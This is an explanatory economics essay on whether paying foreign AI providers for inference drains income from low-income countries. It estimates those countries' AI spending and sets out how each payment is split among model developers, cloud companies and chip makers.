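# Will paying for AI inference drain income from low-income economies?

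## What is paid for when someone in a poor country uses AI, and what would count as a drain?

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT run on specialised computers, most of them in the United States, and a few American and Chinese companies control the best models. People, firms and governments in poorer countries use these systems remotely. Some pay a monthly fee, some pay for the amount of text the system handles, and many pay nothing directly. In 2026 some economists and business people, most of them in India, argued that these payments could become a lasting drain on countries that use AI but own little of it. Others answered that a country gains when it can buy expertise cheaply from abroad. The two sides are often talking about different quantities.

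### What the money buys

Training an AI model is a large one-off expense for its developer. Running the trained model each time someone uses it is called *inference*. Analysts at ORF Middle East, a think tank, describe inference as the recurring cost, because every chatbot question, translation or generated image takes computing power that someone has to pay for. The industry measures this work in *tokens*, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Kapoor and Saad, two Indian policy analysts, note that more tokens and harder tasks require more computing power.

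This gives AI a different cost structure from ordinary software. In Inc42's *The Hidden Dollar Drain Behind India’s AI Rush* (2026), Deepak Gupta, cofounder of the Indian beauty-technology start-up Style Lounge, said that a conventional software firm can serve one more customer for very little, while each skin analysis or chatbot reply in his product can add a new charge. Inference and model use already make up 8–12% of the company's AI and cloud costs, and it expects the share to reach as much as 25%.

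The development researcher Jonathan Donner lists six ways people get AI in *Is Compute the New Airtime?* Two involve open payment. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee for capped use, usually with a bank card, a requirement that already excludes many people in poor countries. A software developer buys metered access, in which the provider charges by the token for requests the developer's program sends to the model.

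In other cases, the payment is harder to see. On a free tier, or in the AI features that Meta and Google put into WhatsApp and web search, the provider bears the cost to win or keep users, or recovers it through advertising. If a Kenyan shop buys the advertisement, some Kenyan money still goes to the foreign platform. An employer or university may buy a licence for its staff or students. A software company may build AI into its product and include the charge in its own price. *AI-as-a-Service* (Quach and Huang, 2026), a paper from the office that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea, adds large contracts in which firms buy AI together with cloud computing (rented storage and processing). Finally, a firm can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may copy, and run it on its own machines, paying for imported chips and local electricity instead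 of a usage fee.

An *AI payment* here means any payment a resident makes for AI use, whether through a subscription, for metered access, or as part of a cloud or software contract.

### Where $100 goes

Suppose a delivery firm in Kampala, Uganda, spends $100 in a month on pay-per-use access to an AI model that answers its customers' messages. If the firm pays the model's developer directly by card, its bank keeps a small charge for converting the currency, the Ugandan treasury may collect some tax, and nearly all the rest goes abroad at once. If the firm buys through a local reseller, the reseller keeps a margin and pays its staff from it.

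A reseller that sells through a cloud company's online marketplace pays that company a fee. Dev Chandrasekhar, a corporate adviser, writes in The Core's *India's Data Centre Boom Leaves Startups And MSMEs Behind* (2026) that Amazon typically charges 3% on subscription software and up to 20% on server-based products, and that Microsoft and Google charge roughly the same. So $3 to $20 of the $100 can go to a foreign cloud company before the model's developer receives anything.

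The developer, most often OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, then spends part of its share on computing power, which it rents from a cloud company or, in Google's case, supplies itself. The cloud company buys chips, mainly from Nvidia, which holds about 80% of the market for high-end chips by the figure Quach and Huang use. Nvidia in turn pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. None of these companies is Ugandan, and each keeps what is left after its costs as profit, though profit margins differ a good deal from one layer to the next.

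Chandrasekhar estimates that Indian start-ups building products on language models pay 90–95% of their software and computing bills in dollars. The rest goes on things like local hosting and accounting tools. He cites no survey for the figure, and it isn't limited to AI spending. It is still a useful indication, since India has many more local suppliers than Uganda.

Moving the computers into the country keeps only part of the money there. India earns construction contracts, land sales, power sales and rents from the data centres that foreign companies use there, but an Indian firm that buys Microsoft's cloud from an Indian data centre still pays Microsoft's global dollar price. More of the money stays when the seller is also local. E2E Networks, a Delhi company, rents out an Nvidia H100 chip for 249 rupees an hour, and the magazine Shaastra describes a service from Yotta, another Indian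 company, that charges by the token. The margin and wages then stay in India, although the chips are imported.

The *retained share* is the part of an AI payment that becomes income or tax revenue in the user's own country. For the Kampala firm paying by card, it is close to zero.

### The oil bill

The best-known version of this worry comes from Sridhar Vembu, cofounder of the Indian business-software company Zoho, who in 2026 likened payments for foreign AI to an "oil import bill". He said Zoho spends "a few million a year" on AI subscriptions. In *AI’s hidden cost for India*, published in The Pioneer at the start of that year, a physicist had made a similar case. India has long run a deficit in goods and covered much of it by selling services, such as software and back-office work. The physicist argued that AI strains this arrangement because Indian firms and ministries pay foreign providers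 every month, while foreign clients pay less for the coding, customer support and documentation that Indians used to sell them.

AI inference resembles imported oil in some respects. Firms need a constant supply, pay in dollars or at dollar-linked prices, and cannot easily stop buying once they have built their work around it. However, Quach and Huang observe that a country can keep a petroleum reserve but cannot stockpile access to a commercial model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two new models, and access returned only on July 1. Prepaid credits are no help during a suspension. Open-weight models can be stockpiled, since users keep a copy.

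The comparison with oil misleads in other respects. Quach and Huang find that the price of a token fell by more than 90% across all grades of model, unlike the price of oil. Petroleum made up 22.4% of India's goods imports in the fiscal year 2026, according to EY's *Economy watch August 2026* (2026), and AI payments are far smaller. People also use the comparison for two kinds of import. Vembu meant usage fees, whereas Agarwal (2026), in *From Oil to AI*, applies it to chips and servers, which a country buys once and then owns for some years.

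The larger difficulty is that an oil bill is not in itself a loss. India sends a great deal of money abroad for oil but would be much poorer without it. Vembu seems to accept something like this for AI. In IANS's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now* (October 2026), he said that lower prices could bring software engineers and digital marketers within reach of businesses that could not afford them before. Sparsh Gupta, who runs the software company Wingify, told Inc42 that owning the computers matters less than building enough profitable Indian products on top of them "to net out positive on the trade". The economist Srinivas Raghavendra warns of a structural outflow of foreign exchange in The India Forum's *India’s Economic Problems aren’t About Currency or Gold* (2026), but he also thinks that India could absorb the cost if the productivity gains spread beyond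 its leading firms. All three agree that India has a bill to pay for AI, but they differ over what it gets in return.

A separate objection is that relying on foreign AI means giving up control. Vivek Raghavan, cofounder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, warned of "technological colonisation" in an interview with Business Today (2026). His company sells domestic models and would gain from a turn away from foreign ones, but the risk is real. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian refiner Nayara Energy from its cloud services and email. A country might reasonably pay something to avoid that risk, as a kind of insurance, but this does not show that it loses income in ordinary years.

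### Three meanings of "drain"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different events.

Money leaves a country whenever a resident pays a foreigner. A Ugandan clinic that buys Indian antibiotics sends money abroad, but few people would say the clinic has impoverished Uganda. Still, a country short of dollars may have to choose between AI and fuel, and a growing outflow can weaken the currency. Raghavendra sees the rupee's recent fall as a symptom of India's growing reliance on imported AI while the rest of its economy lags behind.

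Rent leaves a country when a foreign seller charges more than it needs to cover its costs and earn a normal return, usually because it has few competitors or controls something scarce. This rent is the seller's share of the gain from the trade. Suppose the Kampala firm pays $100 to save $300, and $40 of the $100 is rent. The firm is $200 better off, but it would be $240 better off if competition among sellers eliminated the rent. Uganda would therefore benefit from a lower price, but it would not benefit if the firm stopped buying.

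An economy loses income only when its residents' total income falls, which can happen without any payment for AI. If an American retailer replaces a Philippine call centre with a chatbot, the Philippines pays nothing for the AI, but the retailer stops paying the call centre and Philippine workers lose their wages.

### The accounting

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value produced inside a country. Statisticians calculate it from *value added*, which is a firm's sales minus the goods and services it buys from other firms. If the Kampala firm sells $1,000 of deliveries a month and buys $300 of fuel and other inputs, it adds $700. If it then buys $100 of foreign AI and nothing else changes, it adds $600, and Uganda's GDP is $100 lower. If the AI also lets it sell $150 more with the same staff and fuel, it adds $750, and GDP is $50 higher than before it bought the AI.

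The calculation changes when the foreign company sells through a local subsidiary. The subsidiary might charge the firm the same $100, pay its foreign parent $60 for computing power, spend $15 on Ugandan wages and taxes, and keep $25 as profit. It adds $40 of value inside Uganda, so GDP falls by only $60 before any benefit from the AI. But gross national income (GNI), the income of a country's residents, falls by $85 because it excludes the $25 of profit, which belongs to foreigners. The parent can also take more of the money as payment for computing power and less as profit. If it charges $80 for computing power, leaving $5 of profit, GDP falls by $80 and GNI still falls by $85. GNI is therefore the better measure of whether residents lose.

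The gap between GDP and GNI is large enough to show in official figures. *Who moves up and why?* (World Bank, 2026) reports that Micronesia's economy grew in 2025, but that a sharp drop in net primary income, the item that separates the two measures, held back the gain in GNI.

Local subsidiaries also make AI payments hard to find. Quach and Huang describe a Singaporean firm that buys from Amazon's Singapore subsidiary in Singapore dollars. That purchase does not appear in the balance of payments, the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. A transaction appears only when the subsidiary pays abroad for services, equipment or the use of intellectual property, or sends profits home, and by then it is not identified as related to AI.

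With these pieces, one line is enough to test for a loss of income:

net change in national income = B − (1 − r)P − L

B is the income that AI use creates at home, including costs saved and before subtracting the AI payment. P is the AI payment, r is the share of P that stays in the country, and L is the export earnings that the country loses to AI. In the subsidiary example, r is 0.15, and (1 − r)P is the same $85. The *net transfer* is the formula above with the sign reversed: payments that leave, plus lost exports, minus income created at home. Quach and Huang describe much the same balance when they ask whether gains in productivity and exports can outweigh the payments and the weakening of older service exports.

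B needs the most care, because a saving for one resident may be a loss for another. If the Kampala firm pays $100 for AI and drops a $300 contract with a software house in London, Uganda is $200 better off. If it pays the same $100 and drops a $300 contract with a designer in Kampala, the firm gains $200, the designer loses $300, and Uganda is $100 worse off until the designer finds other work. Similarly, L is an upper limit because some people who lose export work will earn something elsewhere.

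The formula works less well for households. A student in Malawi who learns algebra from a free chatbot benefits, but income statistics will include that benefit only if she later earns more. When a family pays for a subscription, national accounts record equal increases in consumption and imports, so GNI does not change unless the family spends less on local goods. The formula counts the full payment but usually values the benefit at zero, so it tends to show a drain for households.

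### Which countries are "low-income"?

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups every July by gross national income (GNI) per person. The current limit for a low-income economy is $1,175 in 2025, and the lower-middle-income group runs from there to $4,635, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). About 11% of the 218 economies are low-income. The American College of Gastroenterology's *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), a copy of the World Bank's list, names 25, including Uganda, Rwanda, Ethiopia and Malawi. Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria, Bangladesh and India are lower-middle-income. The line is a little arbitrary. Togo crossed it in 2026 mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its measured income per person.

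Most of the evidence comes from countries above the low-income line. The Indian debate is by far the most developed, and the best records of mobile money and outsourcing come from places such as Kenya and the Philippines. The poorest countries buy little AI so far and publish few statistics that would show it. Indian evidence may not carry over directly to Uganda because the two countries differ in two ways, which have opposite effects on the drain. Uganda has fewer resellers, cloud firms and engineers to keep part of each payment at home, so its r is probably lower. It also sells much less office work to foreign clients, so it has less to lose through L.

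## How much do poorer countries pay for AI now?

Official statistics do not show AI payments separately, so researchers have to estimate them from company revenue and data on who uses AI. Quach and Huang of the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) did this for Southeast Asia, Japan and Korea in September 2026. They did not cover the low-income economies, but anyone can repeat their method for them.

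### The AMRO estimate

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year in February 2026. SimilarWeb, a company that measures web traffic, estimates that 0.08% of worldwide traffic to ChatGPT came from Cambodia in the first half of 2026. If Cambodia's share of OpenAI's revenue is the same as its share of ChatGPT traffic, Cambodians pay OpenAI 0.08% of $25 billion, or about $20 million a year.

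But web traffic is a poor guide to what companies buy, and only about 60% of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumer subscriptions. Quach and Huang therefore recalculated without the other 40% and estimated $12 million for Cambodia, $6–10 million for Myanmar and about $1 million for Laos. Their estimate for the whole region apart from China is as much as $4.1 billion.

That is about 0.7% of what these countries spend to import digitally delivered services, meaning services traded across borders over computer networks. The share reaches 3% in Cambodia and 4% in the Philippines. In Singapore, which imports far more digital services of other kinds, it is below 0.1%. These percentages are all too high for 2025, the year Quach and Huang give for them, because they divide 2026 payments by 2025 imports. OpenAI's revenue grew about sevenfold between June 2024 and February 2026, so a year makes a large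 difference.

### What the method gets wrong

The method assumes that users in every country are equally likely to pay, and that those who pay spend the same amount. Quach and Huang acknowledge this, but it is a problem for their estimates. The Philippines has slightly more ChatGPT traffic than South Korea, so they estimate that Filipinos pay OpenAI up to $582 million a year and Koreans up to $557 million, although Koreans are several times richer.

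Spending on the ChatGPT phone app varies widely between countries. The app had earned $10 per download in the United States and $2.91 worldwide, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT dominates mobile AI market*, which uses 2025 figures from the analytics firm Appfigures. Americans provided 38% of its revenue. They made only 10.3% of the downloads, while India led with 13.7%, according to 9to5Mac's *Appfigures*, which covers the same data. These figures imply an average of about $2 per download outside the United States, including Europe and Japan. Prices also differ, as OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India in August 2025 and extended it to 170 more countries before selling it everywhere, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). The equal-payment assumption therefore overstates what a poor country pays.

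Quach and Huang leave out Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and the AI inside cloud and office-software contracts, so their figure is too low. Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $47 billion in May 2026.

### The low-income economies

The traffic data for poorer countries come from Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank working paper. The authors used estimates from Semrush, another web-analytics company, and sorted countries by income group. Their figures for ChatGPT in April 2025 were:

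| Income group | Visits in the month (millions) | Share of internet users who used it | Visits per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,545 | 24% | 8.0 |
| Upper-middle | 1,000 | 5.8% | 7.8 |
| Lower-middle | 816 | 4.7% | 8.2 |
| Low | nearly 10 | 0.7% | 12.4 |

The world total was 4,456 million visits, so the low-income economies accounted for about 0.22%. In the AMRO estimate, which uses a different company's data and a later year, Cambodia's share alone is more than a third of that combined share.

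OpenAI's revenue has doubled since the AMRO calculation. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Growth has stalled since the autumn (Landymore 2026; Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The annualized figure is partly a projection, since OpenAI adds a forecast of customers' usage to the money from active subscriptions.

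With these numbers the AMRO method gives:

- 0.22% of $50 billion, or about $112 million a year, for all of OpenAI's revenue
- 60% of that, or about $67 million, for consumer subscriptions alone

The same calculation for lower-middle-income countries gives about $9 billion, some 80 times the low-income figure. The Indian debate about an AI "oil bill" therefore concerns a far larger flow of money than any in the low-income group.

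The $112 million figure is hard to believe. Liu and colleagues counted only about 0.7 million ChatGPT users in the low-income economies, so they would have to pay an average of about $160 a year each. At $20 a month, two thirds of them would need a year-round subscription. The number of users has certainly grown since April 2025, but the method is also biased upward, because the low-income economies had 0.22% of the visits but only about 0.13% of the users, and more frequent visits bring OpenAI no extra money when the fee is flat.

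A better estimate needs three numbers, the first of which is world spending on AI. OpenAI's annualized revenue is $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier reports (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The earlier figure of about $70 billion reportedly counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Customers who buy through a cloud company pay the full price, so the higher figure is closer to what customers pay for AI. Adding it to Anthropic's annualized revenue in May gives about $117 billion for the two companies, without counting Google, Microsoft and the Chinese providers. World spending is therefore probably at least $120 billion a year and could be $200 billion.

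Low-income countries' share of AI use doubled in the year before April 2025, so it has probably risen since. A reasonable middle estimate is 0.3%, and 0.45% would mean it had doubled again.

Spending per unit of use is the weakest of the three, since no source measures it for low-income economies. In the app figures, users outside the United States spend about 70% of the world average, and the poorest countries must be well below that. However, Daniel Björkegren, writing for the Center for Global Development, argues that early users in low-income countries are mostly wealthier people who live much like residents of rich countries. These users may also pay similar amounts. The plausible range is perhaps 10% to 50% of the world average.

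| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI per year | $120 billion | $150 billion | $200 billion |
| Low-income share of use | 0.13% | 0.3% | 0.45% |
| Spending per unit of use, relative to world average | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| AI payments by low-income economies | $16 million | $110 million | $450 million |
| Share of their GDP | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The last row assumes that low-income economies together produce roughly $600 billion a year. The middle estimate matches the uncorrected one only because the increases from adding the missing companies and the likely growth in use happen to offset the reduction for lower spending per user.

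A rough count of subscribers gives a figure close to the $30 million or so a year that the middle estimate includes for ChatGPT subscriptions. Suppose ChatGPT now has 2 million users in the low-income economies, about three times as many as in April 2025, and one in twenty pays $20 a month. Together they would pay $24 million a year. Both the user count and the paying rate are guesses, so this shows only that the middle estimate is not absurd.

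The web data may also miss many users. Liu and colleagues note that web traffic omits AI inside other services, business accounts and requests that developers' programs send directly to a model. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* found that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools, against 14.1% in the Global South. That gap is less than twofold, much narrower than the one Liu and colleagues found for ChatGPT. If low-income economies actually accounted for 1% of use and spent a quarter of the world average per unit of use, they would pay $375 million, which is still within the range.

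Divided among 25 countries, the middle estimate is about $4.5 million each. Zoho alone spends about as much on AI subscriptions.

### Why official statistics cannot settle it

Suppose a bank in Lilongwe, Malawi, buys office software with a built-in AI assistant from a reseller in Johannesburg. If Malawi's statisticians see the payment at all, they will record it as an import of computer services from South Africa. The invoice may not list the AI separately from the rest of the software, and Malawi's accounts will not show the American company that runs the model.

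The different ways of buying AI make spending on it hard to track. Quach and Huang point out that a consumer subscription, a cloud contract, metered access and a consulting project may fall into different statistical categories. Companies also route bills through regional headquarters, and local-currency purchases from a subsidiary, like the Singaporean firm's from Amazon, stay out of the balance of payments. The AI payments that are recorded are mixed with much larger flows. In Vietnam, Malaysia and Thailand, charges for the use of intellectual property are already the largest category of digitally delivered imports, and a few million dollars of AI spending would not stand out.

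The totals are also uncertain. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a model to estimate how much of countries' reported trade in services was delivered over computer networks. The available figures for Vietnam disagree so much that Quach and Huang left its percentage out of their main results. Using the WTO's figure, ChatGPT alone would account for 6.3–10.5% of Vietnam's digitally delivered imports, far above the share in any other country they studied.

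They recommend that governments combine trade statistics with card-settlement data, tax records, business surveys, cloud-procurement records and disclosures from the AI companies. Disclosure would probably be quickest. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* gave the company's first country-by-country data on ChatGPT use. The data cover free and paid individual accounts but don't include how much each country's users pay. Since OpenAI can count messages by country, it can presumably count subscription fees by country too.

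### Why low-income economies pay so little

Most people in low-income countries do not use AI. The World Bank reports that only 27% of people in these countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries, and that fewer than 5% have basic digital skills. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that a mobile package with five gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of an average person's budget in low-income countries, or nearly half of what remains after food. Households pay this money to mobile operators, not AI companies, but they have to spend it before they can use a chatbot.

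People who do get online can often use AI without paying. Michigan Public (2026) reported in June that OpenAI let free users send its default model 10 messages every five hours before moving them to a weaker one. That is enough for a student with a few questions, but not for someone who uses AI all day.

The price is also high relative to incomes. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is a fifth of average income even in a country at the top of the low-income group. The online essay *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies a test that the United Nations has used for digital services, under which a service is affordable if it costs at most 2% of average income. By that test, $20 a month is affordable only where average income is at least $12,000 a year, not far below the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country. In a country at the top of the low-income group, a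 subscription would have to cost less than $2 a month to be affordable. Some well-off people in Kampala or Kigali can easily afford $20, but there are not many of them.

Some people who could afford a subscription lack the bank card that providers usually require, or have one that does not work for payments abroad. Where a central bank rations dollars, banks may cap what customers can spend abroad each month, or block foreign payments when dollars run short. A cap is a bigger problem for software developers who pay for metered access than for subscribers, because a developer's bill rises with use and can exceed the cap mid-month.

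The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that firms give lack of knowledge and high costs as their main reasons for not adopting AI. It also finds that AI use among firms in developing countries has risen fast enough to match the United States, but that smaller firms lag and that the gap is wider for more complex uses. Complex uses are the ones that lead to large metered bills. Most developing countries in such comparisons are middle-income, so the report does not establish how many firms in Malawi or Chad pay for AI.

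### Is being left out worse than paying?

Given these numbers, many development researchers think the poorest countries' problem is too little AI rather than too much spending on it. An article published by eTrade for all, a partnership that helps developing countries with online trade, says AI has barely begun to spread in low-income countries and warns of "a new form of technological exclusion". Mahler and colleagues worry about a permanent global divide.

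If low-income economies pay $110 million a year for AI, and all of that money goes abroad and buys nothing useful, they lose 0.02% of GDP. Quach and Huang cite a World Bank estimate that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies. The share in low-income economies is surely smaller. But if AI raised output by 10% in jobs that produce only 1% of their GDP, they would gain 0.1% of GDP, five times what they pay. The gain they miss by not using AI could easily be larger than their payments.

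This depends on AI being useful to people who do not use it, which usage data cannot establish. Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons why the few users in low-income countries visit ChatGPT so often. It may replace tutors, textbooks and professional advice that are scarce or expensive there, in which case many non-users would benefit too. Early users may instead be unusually motivated students and professionals, whose habits reveal little about what a farmer would gain. Some may also be asking questions for friends and relatives who have no access. A little evidence suggests that AI is useful beyond the elite. Björkegren's team gave a chatbot to a group of teachers in Sierra Leone, who used it more often than web search, mostly to look up facts. But teachers can read and have phones, and most adults in the poorest countries work on farms or in small trade, so the finding may not apply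 to them.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is closing. Björkegren notes that it seemed to shrink in ChatGPT data from 2024 to 2025 but grew in Microsoft's later figures. The answer depends heavily on the measure. In April 2024 an internet user in a high-income country visited ChatGPT about 40 times as often as one in a low-income country. A year later the ratio was less than 25, but the difference in visits per person had more than doubled. Mahler and colleagues, citing Liu and colleagues and Semrush, give a ratio of nearly 50 for May 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of less than 25 a month earlier. OpenAI reports that parts of Africa, Latin America and Oceania are catching up, but it bases this on countries' ranks, and the three countries that rose most, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, are not low-income.

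A country can lose export work to AI even if it uses little AI itself, and Quach and Huang report early signs of this in outsourcing. If internet users in low-income economies took up ChatGPT at the lower-middle-income rate, 4.7% instead of 0.7%, and spending on AI rose in proportion, payments would grow from $110 million to nearly $800 million a year, or about 0.13% of GDP. Cheaper data, cheaper plans and local payment methods would let more people use AI, but they would also increase the amount of money that leaves the country.

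## Who receives the money, and how much of it is profit?

Most of what a poor country pays for AI goes to a few American companies. Some of them lose money and others earn very large profits, so a $100 payment may not cover the cost of the service, or it may include substantial economic rent. Outsiders knew little of this until October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts before offering shares to the public.

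### What the developers spend

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion, or $58 of every $100 of revenue. Another $12 was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. About $33 covered everything else, including staff, sales and the share that cloud companies keep when they sell Anthropic's models. Anthropic counts that share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

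The $58 pays for training new models as well as running existing ones. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic publishes neither the number of tokens it processes nor the cost of each, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost of answering one request. PitchBook (2026), writing before the accounts appeared, estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) at about 44%. That now looks low, because all of Anthropic's computing that quarter, including training, took only 48% of its revenue.

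OpenAI's costs are much further above its revenue. It spent about $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). For each dollar of revenue, it spent about $1.46 on research and development, $0.46 on sales and marketing, and $0.69 on other costs, mainly serving customers. In the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent $2.09 for each dollar of revenue.

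### Who is behind the computing bill

Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion went to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. Anthropic spreads its commitments across more suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its future computing commitments as $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft, at least $160 billion for chips from Broadcom, and up to $86 billion to two smaller cloud firms, Nscale and Lambda. All of these companies are American except Nscale, which is British.

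Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI inference. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its server and cooling, draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 13 cents an hour, about 5% of the 249 rupees (a little under $3) an hour that E2E Networks charges for the chip in Delhi. A country that hosts a data centre therefore earns little per request from selling it power.

Margins are highest on chips. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% and its operating profit about 60% of revenue. Nobody publishes accounts for the whole chain, but three assumptions give a rough split of $100 paid to Anthropic: cloud companies keep 20% of what they charge, half of the computing bill goes to chip designers with Nvidia's margins, and the factories that make the chips and memory keep 45%. The split leaves out the donation charge because it is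 unrelated to serving customers.

| | Receives | Keeps as operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (United States) | $100 | $8 |
| Cloud companies (mostly United States) | $58 | $12 |
| Chip designers (mostly United States) | $29 | $17 |
| Chip and memory makers (Taiwan, South Korea) | $7 | $3 |

Each row is paid out of the row above it. The profits add up to about $41, with a range of $27 to $53 if the cloud margin varies from 10% to 35% and the chip share from 30% to 60%. Economic rent is smaller, because part of the profit is the normal return that investors in data centres and chip factories need. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, so they keep some profit that would otherwise go to Nvidia.

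OpenAI and its suppliers, by contrast, probably lost money on ChatGPT overall. In the table, the suppliers keep about $32 of the $58 spent on computing, or 55%, as profit. At that rate, they would have made about $115 if OpenAI had spent all of its $209 on computing, barely more than OpenAI's $109 loss. Because some of the $209 went to staff and marketing, their actual profit was probably smaller than the loss. Nvidia did make a profit, but OpenAI's investors paid for much of it.

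### Is it rent or a subsidy?

OpenAI's customers as a group paid more than it cost to serve them, and its loss came from developing new models and finding new customers. Its gross margin rose from 33% to 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

So a Ugandan subscriber can pay too much relative to the cost of serving her but too little relative to OpenAI's full costs. Training a model costs the same whether or not anyone in Uganda uses it, so an extra Ugandan user adds only the cost of answering her requests, which her fee more than covers. But if every user paid only that cost, nobody would finance the next model. If the whole investment counts as a cost, OpenAI currently earns no rent.

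Competition or bargaining can lower the prices poor countries pay by reducing rent. But if a price is already below cost, lowering it further requires cheaper computing or investors who cover larger losses. On the middle estimate, payments from all low-income economies total $110 million a year, so even a 30% rent would be only $33 million.

A single quarter's results are also weak evidence about profit. Anthropic contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, which Strauss and O'Reilly compare to an airline leasing planes before it has sold the seats. Its $974 million profit in the second quarter became a loss in the third, largely because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing at much higher prices. Companies with spare chips to rent out earned extra profit because chips were scarce.

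### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

Token prices have fallen quickly. Quach and Huang cite a study that found quality-adjusted prices fell about 80% in two years, or roughly 55% a year. The cuts have continued. OpenAI regained momentum in the third quarter partly through "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Customers spend more even though prices have fallen, because they use far more tokens. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. If OpenAI's quality-adjusted prices fell by 80% while its revenue grew sevenfold, its customers bought about 35 times as much, though the price and revenue figures cover only roughly the same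 period.

Agents explain part of the growth. An agent is a program that lets a model carry out a task in several steps, and at each step it usually sends the model everything that has happened so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a single question uses 2,000, but a task with 20 steps uses 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 420,000. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens. Providers often charge less for text the model has already read, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count.

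The delivery firm in Kampala answers 10,000 messages a month, using 5,000 tokens for each, so it buys 50 million tokens. At $2 per million, it pays $100. If the price falls by 80%, to $0.40, the same work costs $20. But the firm then switches to an agent that reads the message, looks up the order, checks where the driver is and writes a reply. If each of these four steps adds 5,000 tokens and also processes the tokens from earlier steps again, one message takes 5,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), or 50,000 tokens. The firm now buys 500 million tokens a month and pays $200.

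If the price falls by 80%, the bill grows whenever token use rises more than fivefold. The firm may well be better off, since the agent does more of the work.

### Competition between models, concentration underneath

The market for models is fairly competitive. Quach and Huang list six developers, including Chinese and French ones, that have taken turns offering the best performance for the price. An individual can switch chatbots in minutes. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own computing commitments are fixed.

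Open-weight models also limit what developers can charge. Quach and Huang find that the best of them trailed the best closed models by roughly four to six months as of June 2026, and that the gap had never closed. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so when a six-month-old model does the work well, a developer cannot charge much more than the cost of running an open-weight one. Firms that need the newest model for difficult work get less protection from high prices.

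There is also evidence of market power. Four American companies received 96% of what businesses outside China spent on direct access to language models in 2025. Quach and Huang also report that the cost of training a leading model has grown two- to threefold each year since 2016 and could pass $1 billion by 2027, which few new companies could afford. Switching providers is harder for firms than for individuals because firms may have built their software, security checks and purchasing around one provider. The firm in Kampala could easily replace a simple chatbot, but replacing an agent connected to its orders and drivers would take longer.

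The market is most concentrated further down the supply chain. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* attributes Nvidia's lead in AI chips to an early start and to software that developers already know. TSMC does at least 80% of advanced chip manufacturing, a single Dutch company makes the machines it needs, and three companies supply the fast memory that AI chips use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the cloud market, where providers can also charge customers to move their data out.

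A customer in Malawi has a real choice of models, but most of them depend on the same few suppliers of chips and computing. As a result, price competition between developers has reduced their own profit margins more than Nvidia's. Economists disagree about how long such unusually high profits last once rivals start making their own chips.

### If prices rise

To cover its third-quarter costs through higher prices alone, with no change in use, OpenAI would have to charge 2.09 times as much. A $20 monthly subscription would then cost about $42, or $504 a year, which is 43% of average income in an economy at the top of the low-income group. If every provider raised prices by the same factor, low-income economies' payments would rise from $110 million to $230 million, or about 0.04% of their GDP.

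In practice, many users would stop paying. The Kampala firm that saved $300 by paying $100 would still be $91 ahead after the price increase, but a firm that saved $150 would stop using AI. If that firm had already let go of the people who used to do the work, it would be worse off than if it had never started. Students would mostly return to the free version, if it still existed.

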